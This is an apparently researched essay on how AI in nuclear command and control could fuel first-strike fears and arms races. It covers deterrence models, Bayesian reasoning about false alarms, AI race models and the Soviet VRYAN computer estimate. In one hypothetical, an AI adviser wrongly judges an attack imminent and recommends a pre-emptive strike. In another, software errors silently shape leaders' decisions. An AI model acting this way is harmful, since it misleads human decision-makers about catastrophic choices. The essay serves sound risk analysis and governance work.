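# AI in nuclear forces: how suspicion of a first strike drives an arms race, and the rules proposed to restrain it

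## Nuclear deterrence and the places where AI enters it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nuclear forces have used automation and older kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes. Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is newer. Militaries want it because satellites, radars and intercepted messages produce far more data than people can read in the time a nuclear crisis allows. A government that suspects a rival of using AI analysis or a simulation to build a case for attacking first may rush its own automation and skimp on testing it. This danger is less dramatic than a computer launching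 missiles by itself, which public debate tends to focus on.

### Deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A country that keeps all its missiles in fixed silos at locations its rivals know has a weak second-strike capability. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks strengthen it because an attacker must find them before destroying them. A disarming strike, also called a counterforce strike, is a first strike that aims to defeat deterrence by destroying the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

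Strategists also sort first strikes by motive. A state launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a preventive strike to counter a more distant threat, such as a rival whose arsenal will be far larger in ten years. AI can supply evidence for either. An adviser who argues for pre-emption has to claim that an attack will come within hours or days, and will point to sensors and intelligence reports. The case for prevention rests on a longer-term forecast, for which a simulation may be the main evidence.

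Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with arms race stability, in which neither side has a reason to build up its forces. Second-strike capability supports crisis stability largely by giving leaders time. If they are confident that their submarines would survive an attack, they can wait when an alarm is ambiguous. Their rivals know that waiting looks like the riskier choice to leaders who expect to lose most of their weapons in the first half hour.

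One way to protect vulnerable missiles is launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors report an incoming nuclear attack, before any warhead lands. The United States keeps this option for its land-based missiles. The Defense and State Departments tend to call it "launch under attack", because several independent sensors would have to confirm the attack first. Su and colleagues find that label misleading, since the missiles would still leave before anything had exploded. Leaders would have to decide quickly and on sensor data alone, because an intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, and detection, confirmation and consultation take up part of that time.

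### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry out nuclear orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, which engineers added piece by piece over decades. The system must meet what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement, which means that a launch the president orders must always go through and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. The American system is the best documented. China's is newer and simpler, and India and Pakistan put theirs under collective authorities, but all these systems must carry warnings up to leaders and orders back down.

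AI can either advise or control along this path. It advises if a person must act on its output before anything happens, and it controls if its output triggers the next step directly. "Human in the loop" means that a machine cannot act until a person decides it should. People usually apply the phrase to the launch decision, but the question of whether AI advises or controls also arises at every stage before and after it.

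The path starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in flight. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect machine learning to help separate real launches from normal activity and warheads from decoys. Software already helps determine which signals people see, because the system automatically generates and classifies an alert when a signal passes a preset threshold.

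Warning assessment comes next, the judgment of whether the alert is real and whom it threatens. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but it describes the work in unusual detail. It divides warning into detection (picking an event out of background noise such as solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the event threatens anyone) and notification of the command centres. Operators can adjust the sensitivity of each step, which raises or lowers the number of false reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

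The main protection against false reports of an attack is a rule that two different kinds of sensor, normally infrared and radar, should both detect it. AI could weaken this protection by causing both readings to be wrong at once. Suppose each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given night, and the two fail independently. Both will then be wrong together about one night in a million. If a single program interprets both feeds, and has a flaw that makes it misread both during the same odd event, the chance of a double error could rise towards one in a thousand, while the screen still shows two confirmations. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to fuse sensor data to reduce false alarms, and it may well do so. That depends partly on whether officers can still see what each sensor reported before the software combined the data.

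Hayes also writes that commanders of troops within range of short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because they have minutes at most to react, whereas strategic warning has to be nearly free of error. The same satellites serve both kinds of warning. In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce that safeguard to one action.

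Once officers believe a warning, planners and their software prepare options and advise commanders on what to destroy. Existing tools calculate trajectories, likely points of impact and the time remaining, and let commanders run "what-if" scenarios. Saltini and colleagues foresee AI that would keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence changes, whereas older methods used fixed flight profiles and plans that staff had drawn up in advance.

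In the American system, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. An AI could summarise the situation or recommend a course of action, but it would control the decision only if it could authorise a launch without the president. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

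After the decision, software again takes over much of the work. It composes an authenticated order, called the emergency action message, which Strategic Command's operations centre in Omaha, Nebraska, can send to silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the ground stations, aircraft relay the message. AI could route it around damaged or jammed links faster than any human operator. At this stage a person has already given the order, and the danger is that the message arrives late or altered. The crews then launch the weapons. Su and colleagues list uses of AI in the weapon itself, for guidance, navigation and choosing a course of action against missile defences. Such a weapon steers itself, but a person has already made the decision to launch it.

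### How advice can shape the decision

Keeping AI out of the launch order therefore still allows it into most of the steps that lead to that order. This is the main point of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, and about leaders not knowing that AI was involved in producing it. Many American NC3 systems carry both conventional and nuclear traffic, so a tool that an air force buys for ordinary surveillance can supply information for nuclear decisions without anyone having approved that use.

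In a hypothetical case, an image-recognition program mislabels a column of lorries as mobile missile launchers. An analyst passes the label on, and the morning intelligence summary reports that the rival has dispersed its missiles. That evening, a warning officer sees an unclear radar track and interprets it in light of the summary. The planners, told to expect the worst, put the early strike options at the top of the list. A person approved every step, but the original error came from a program that the president's briefing may not mention.

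Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes such errors harder to catch. Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. The best-known case of someone resisting it dates from September 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his own reasons to doubt the new system and judged the report false. An officer would have less reason to doubt a system that had been right for years and could produce a fluent explanation of its conclusions.

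The list of options has a similar influence. A president with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from that list, so its order and omissions matter. Nuclear crises have been few, as Su and colleagues note, so there is very little real data for training a model or checking the options it lists. A ranking of nuclear options therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that people built into the model or its simulated cases, and a score on a screen does not show those assumptions.

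The case for AI looks strongest when it gives leaders more time. If software can assess a warning in two minutes instead of six, leaders gain four minutes to think, and Su and colleagues count extra time among the possible benefits. But a command that assesses warnings faster can plan to fire sooner instead, and a rival that notices may shorten its own schedule in response. Neighbouring countries have very little time to begin with. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its response.

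Shanahan thinks faster timelines and less human involvement would probably do more harm than better warning would do good. This is only an experienced officer's judgment, and he concedes that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. Experts also disagree about how far AI has already been integrated. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put it directly into NC3, while two months earlier Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun. They cited work by American nuclear weapons laboratories with commercial AI models, which is weak evidence about what warning centres use. Secrecy makes it just as hard to establish that integration has not begun.

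AI is also difficult to cover in arms control agreements because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a software update in a command post. This is partly why many proposals are for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as notifications or hotlines that make intentions clearer without limiting weapons. In 1987, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Hayes proposes, as a minimum starting point, that nuclear-armed states share their procedures for handling missile warnings.

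### The setting in late 2026

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the central limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China. China now has more than 600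 warheads, and Perry World House speaks of three nuclear "peers", but the term overstates China's position because the United States and Russia still hold nearly 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The leaders of all three met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Croucher could find no date, venue or agenda for it. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Some governments have made non-binding statements about human control over nuclear weapons, but no legal framework obliges any nuclear-armed state to keep a human in the loop, and the three largest powers have no agreed rules for AI in the rest of their nuclear operations.

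## How suspicion becomes a reason to strike first and to cut safeguards

Washington, Moscow and Beijing have no agreed rules for AI across most of their nuclear operations, so each has to guess what the others are building and how they intend to use it. In the late 1950s, strategists worked out how guesses like these could start a war that neither side wanted. Their reasoning was not about AI, but it helps identify which uses of AI would make such a war more likely. A separate and much newer set of models covers the other half of the problem, the temptation to deploy a technology before testing it properly.

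### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy, used this scene to open a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The book was first published in 1960, and the chapter grew out of *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. Schelling wanted to know whether fear could escalate in this way between two governments that calculate coolly, or only between frightened people.

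His first model produced no spiral. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance, which both know, of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident. If that chance is 20 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below 50 percent, fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the risk of war, because each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack. Above 50 percent, war is certain.

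The spiral appears once warning systems can make mistakes. An operator can dismiss an attacking plane as a seagull, or mistake a seagull for a plane and set off "retaliation" against a country that has not attacked. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will therefore accept weaker evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and loosens its own criteria. Each is responding sensibly to the other, but together they make war more likely. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments either settle at a higher level of risk or keep growing without settling.

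Both sides would gain from an agreement to make their warning systems less sensitive, but neither could check the other's compliance. Sensitivity depends on how long officers will wait to be sure, which no inspector can see in the equipment. Schelling thought the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to the other's warning system, but he also warned that some technical improvements could lead both sides to run a higher risk of false alarm.

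Schelling had more hope for protecting the weapons themselves, so that both sides could wait before responding to a doubtful alarm. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that a weapon that can only kill people is defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, whereas one that can find and destroy missiles gives its owner a reason to use it early.

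### How defensive steps alarm a rival

Schelling's two sides already fear each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that are content with what they have can come to fear each other too. The security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid a rival's coast or cut off its colonies.

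The severity of the dilemma depends largely on how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival wrongly, and that harm is greatest for a state that a surprise attack could destroy. Jervis adds that the dilemma is worse if attacking is easier than defending, and worse still if nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI for nuclear forces often meets the last of these conditions. A program that searches satellite images for missile launchers can warn that a rival is preparing to attack and also show planners where to aim. A government that discovers its rival has such a program cannot tell from that alone which use the rival intends, and will probably plan for the worse one.

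Leaders' beliefs about the advantage of attacking matter as much as whether that advantage exists. In the summer of 1914, according to Jervis, both sides on the continent thought that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so too. Only after the armies had marched did the war show that the defence had an overwhelming advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far cleverer than people. They reply that he may be right, but that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack. Unlike planes and missiles, AI is hard for intelligence agencies to count, so two governments may each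 conclude that they are ahead.

### The threshold for striking first

A simple model shows when fear of an attack makes striking first look better than waiting. Suppose a state loses 0 in peace, *a* if it strikes first, and *b* if it is struck first. Both kinds of war are terrible, but being struck first is worse, so *b* is greater than *a*. If the state believes the chance of an attack is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, while striking has a certain loss of *a*. Striking looks better once *p* is greater than *a/b*.

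Let *b* be 100. If the rival has hidden its weapons well, most of them would survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, so let *a* be 90. The state would then strike only if it were more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. If better targeting lets it destroy far more of the rival's weapons and brings *a* down to 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent. Its leaders would then strike on weaker evidence, even though they are no more aggressive than before.

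Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist, had derived a more general version of this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) and called it the "critical risk". He was mainly interested in how one side's weapons change the other side's critical risk. His example was a proposal to station American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added very little to American retaliation, because a well-planned Soviet attack could have destroyed them on the ground. But they would have lowered both countries' thresholds by making an American first strike more effective, and therefore worse for the Soviet Union to suffer.

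The same thing happens in the numerical example. Suppose the rival still loses 90 by striking first, but the improved targeting raises its loss from being struck first from 100 to 150. Its threshold drops from 90 percent to 60, even though it has bought no new weapons. The rival also knows that the first state now needs to be only 40 percent sure of being attacked before it strikes, so the rival has good reason to raise its estimate of the danger. If the first state notices this, it has more reason to expect an attack than it did before it improved its targeting.

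Submarines, by contrast, raise the threshold. If enough weapons would survive a first strike for *a* to equal *b*, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and a state gains nothing by striking first even if it is certain an attack is coming. AI that could track submarines or mobile missiles would reduce this protection, and so would a rival's mistaken belief that AI could track them.

This model is very crude. Leaders in a real crisis could also disperse their bombers, call the rival's leaders or wait two minutes for another radar reading. The loss from striking may depend on whether the rival really was about to attack, but the model sets it at *a* either way. A single number also obscures the horror of ordering a nuclear attack, which may restrain leaders more than any calculation. Ellsberg called his own version no more than "a machine for asking useful questions". But he also complained that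 officials who rejected such frameworks as too simple then made decisions using even cruder ones they had never written down.

### How suspicion changes the meaning of an alarm

In the last minutes, leaders will get their estimate of *p* mostly from a warning system. Suppose that a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real still depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, though most people would guess that an alarm from such an accurate system is almost certainly real.

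Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack during any one monitoring period is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that any given alarm signals an attack is about 1 percent.

If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, they would expect 1,000 attacks over 100,000 periods. The same system would catch 990 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean about a 91 percent chance of attack. That figure is higher only because leaders were more suspicious before the alarm, since the satellites, the software and the signal on the screen are the same as before.

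| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

The reasoning in this example is sound, since it follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The danger is that the initial suspicion may be unfounded, and an AI forecast or a simulation could easily produce such a suspicion. If an analyst reports that a model now puts the chance of war at 1 in 100, the next false alarm becomes far more convincing, even though the analyst has detected no missiles. Soviet intelligence was already using a computer to produce warning estimates of this general kind around 1980.

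False alarms are more dangerous when a state needs less certainty to strike. A state that must be 90 percent sure it is under attack will act on a single alarm only if it already put the chance of attack at about 1 in 110 or higher. A state that must be only 40 percent sure will act if it started from about 1 in 1,500. Better targeting has therefore cut the suspicion needed to turn a false alarm into a war by a factor of more than ten. A launch in response to a false alarm is a first strike, even if the leaders who order it believe they are under attack.

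Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree guards against this. In calm times, it takes two independent alarms to raise the chance of an attack to 91 percent, the level that one alarm gives in a crisis, so officers who see only one have good reason to hold back. But if a single program has misread both feeds, the chance of an attack is still about 1 percent, while officers who trust the confirmation will think it is 91 percent.

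The example also makes the warning system look more reliable than it may be, because it holds the error rate fixed. In a crisis, forces disperse, exercises look like preparations for an attack, and operators may have turned up the sensitivity. If this raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the chance that an alarm means a real attack falls from 91 percent to 50 percent. Leaders who remember the system's peacetime record would then trust it too much in the crisis. Nobody knows these numbers very well, since there has never been a nuclear missile attack on which to test a detector.

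### Racing to the bottom on safety

In the models so far, each side's warning and planning systems are fixed. Fear also affects how carefully a government builds these systems. In a race to the bottom, each side cuts testing, safeguards or human review for fear that the other will do so first.

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this picture of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. In the version of the dilemma it describes, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum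 think racing is so risky for the racer that even a side racing alone would be worse off than if it had held back. Racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but governments can influence whether their rivals do.

If they are right, the game looks more like the stag hunt that Jervis borrows from the philosopher Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag but will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear warning seems closer to the stag hunt, since a government gains little from an unreliable warning program even if its rivals have none. Targeting software is a harder case, because a lead there could bring a real military advantage.

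Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competitors would cut safety. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works equals the safety level it chose, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it does not mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

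When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes a victory more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Adding a third team raises this to 67 percent. Halving the enmity between the original two removes the risk, because neither team minds losing enough to cut safety.

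Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. Still with two teams and full enmity, but with μ set to 2 so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, the risk is one third, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If everyone knows everything, the risk rises to about 42 percent, because two closely matched teams can both see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, however, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

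*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to wait or deploy what they have. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win the competition, but also makes a shared disaster more likely. In nuclear forces, such a disaster would be something like a war set off by a faulty program. The paper gives the example of an AI adviser that wrongly concludes an attack is imminent and recommends a pre-emptive strike.

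States have less reason to wait as the technology gets safer, which can defeat the purpose of making it safer. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may hold back as well. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both governments would then go ahead. Further improvements do help once the technology is already fairly safe. These figures assume that the two states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour open to them. For nuclear forces, this suggests examining how a commander would use a warning program once it had passed its tests.

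A state that is behind can be more tempted to cut corners than one that is tied with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is far behind tends to give up, but one that is behind, still capable and desperate to avoid losing may gamble on an unsafe version of the technology because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, the danger can fall.

### When it helps to know more about a rival

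The finding that ignorance is safer would be a problem for arms control, which relies heavily on notifications and inspections. It depends partly on a simplifying assumption by Armstrong and colleagues that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck. They call the importance of a lead "decisiveness". A state that is half a point ahead has a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10.

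When information is public, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. Not knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous. American uncertainty about Germany's work on an atomic bomb, for example, helped to push the Manhattan Project forward despite early fears that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

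Whether openness about AI capabilities reduces the nuclear risk depends on how much a small lead is worth. As long as submarines and mobile missiles can survive an attack, a state gains nothing from a slightly better analysis program, and openness should reduce the risk. If a small advantage in tracking could expose most of a rival's weapons, the same openness might set off a scramble to get ahead. Schelling argued that a state not planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to be able to see that for itself. Governments could reassure a rival without revealing how close the race is by sharing their testing standards, or who has to approve a warning before it reaches the president.

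Openness can also be part of a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for winning is large, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes.

All these models treat safety mainly as something that slows a state down. For an early-warning system this is only partly true, because a military that skips testing may get a system that fails when needed, which officers have their own reasons to avoid. The models also treat each state as a single actor, leaving out contractors who want a sale and inspectors who can block it. Most of them assume that the race ends with a winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. This may make them too optimistic about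 nuclear forces, since nuclear rivals run their warning systems side by side for decades, and a mistake by either could start a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version where the loser's precautions count too, and found that the more they count, the more dangerous the race becomes, because a state that takes precautions slows only itself while its rival shares the benefit.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

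Many scholars object to calling any of this an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they tend to share this objection. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the competition over it concerns products and profits. It is also unclear that everyone is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI was under way in July 2025, and as late as October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Loose talk of an arms race may itself do harm, because a government that hears it will be quicker to see a rival's commercial data centre as a weapon.

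The objection is a good one against calling AI development as a whole an arms race. It is much weaker for military uses, where, as Hatz also reports, scholars accept that an arms race can take place. Software that finds missile launchers or ranks strike options is built for a specific military purpose and for use against a specific rival. The race is in quality rather than numbers, which makes it harder to measure and cap.

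Even a real arms race need not lead to war, and the statistical evidence that Emery-Xu and colleagues review is mixed. Early studies linked rapid arming to the outbreak of war, but a 1997 study by the political scientist Susan Sample found that the link did not hold for races that involved nuclear build-ups. One possible reason is that nuclear states have usually kept enough of their weapons safe from a first strike. Schelling's spiral can also occur without an arms race. Two countries with fixed arsenals could still frighten each other into war if each had vulnerable forces, a fallible warning system and a reason to suspect the other.

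## The Soviet computer estimate of an American first strike, 1979 to 1984

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had vulnerable forces, a fallible warning system and a growing suspicion of the United States. It kept no bombers ready for immediate take-off and only 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines at sea, and a spy ring had shown Moscow how well the Americans could track those submarines. These details come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House panel. The US government released the review in 2015 with many passages blacked out. It is also the main public source on a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, used to estimate when the United States might be tempted to strike first.

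### A score for Soviet strength

In the late 1970s the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The Politburo approved the idea, and a model that compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union and the United States went into service in 1979. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB used the same name, or the shorter RYAN, for a worldwide search by its officers for signs of American war preparations, now usually called Operation RYAN.

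The Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The military and economic specialists who built it reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. State planners contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves, and about 200 KGB employees kept the data current. The Board did not know the individual elements, and its report does not include their weights or the formula that combined them. The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month.

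| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model gave by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

In a partly blacked-out passage, the Board reports that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below the threshold of 40. This is the most alarming claim about the threshold, but it has the weakest support, because readers cannot tell who made it or how that person knew. The Board also found no sign that anyone had connected the model to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

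The model's main weakness was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. On that assumption, they could treat a measure of Soviet weakness as a warning of war. If the American total grew 5 percent a year faster than the Soviet one, the Soviet score would fall from 60 to 45 in about six years and to 40 less than three years later, even if nobody in Washington was considering a war. A Soviet attack at that point would have been closer to a preventive strike than a pre-emptive one, because it would have been a response to a long decline.

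Economic strength is also a poor guide to a country's second-strike capability. The Board thought Soviet forces really were weak by that more relevant measure. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime objectives. The Board suspected that a computer model especially appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

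### The search for signs of an attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made warning of an attack the agency's top priority. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a standing order to look for NATO preparations for a nuclear attack. The office had to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing.

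The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs officers were to look for. The catalogue survives in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Some of the signs are military, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage or the hurried departure of missile submarines. Others concern the behavior of officials, such as an unusual number of cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls. Officers in London also had instructions to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

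Most of these things also happen in peacetime. The historian Simon Miles, who worked from the archives of former Soviet allies, reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the final list had 292 indicators. Suppose each indicator had only a 1 percent chance of appearing in a given week for an innocent reason, independently of the rest. Officers searching honestly would then see about three a week on average, and at least one in 95 percent of weeks, even if nobody was planning an attack.

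KGB experts were aware of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), by Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, records a meeting in August 1984. There, Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, cautioned the East Germans against being deceived by a large number of indicators. He also warned that a surprise attack might come without many of the preparations on the list, because about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

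### How the reports fed the fear

The London residency is the best-documented example, largely because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there, was secretly working for the British. According to the Board, none of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed an American surprise attack was near. Two of them complained to the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the residency might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

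They still had reasons to send something. Headquarters issued reminders when the fortnightly reports did not arrive, and it praised the ones it liked. The London residency sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors because it was required to report blood drives, and headquarters called the story especially interesting. In March 1984 the residency took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow with top priority, marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so an analyst in Moscow could easily have mistaken this one for secret intelligence.

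In Moscow, such reports looked like confirmation from officers on the spot. But headquarters had told those officers what to look for, and they had kept their doubts out of the cables. As more reports arrived, their superiors grew more worried and asked for more, which the Board describes as "a self-reinforcing cycle". Such suspicion can make the next false alarm far more convincing, as the earlier example of Bayes' rule showed.

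American actions also fitted the theory. The FBI noted that some American double agents had passed on material that Moscow could take as hinting at a pre-emptive attack. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to intercept missiles in flight. Soviet planners thought such a shield looked most useful against the few Soviet missiles that would survive an American first strike. The Nuclear Museum quotes Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer at the embassy in Washington, as later recalling that the plan "jibed beautifully with the RYAN concept".

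### The false alarm of September 1983

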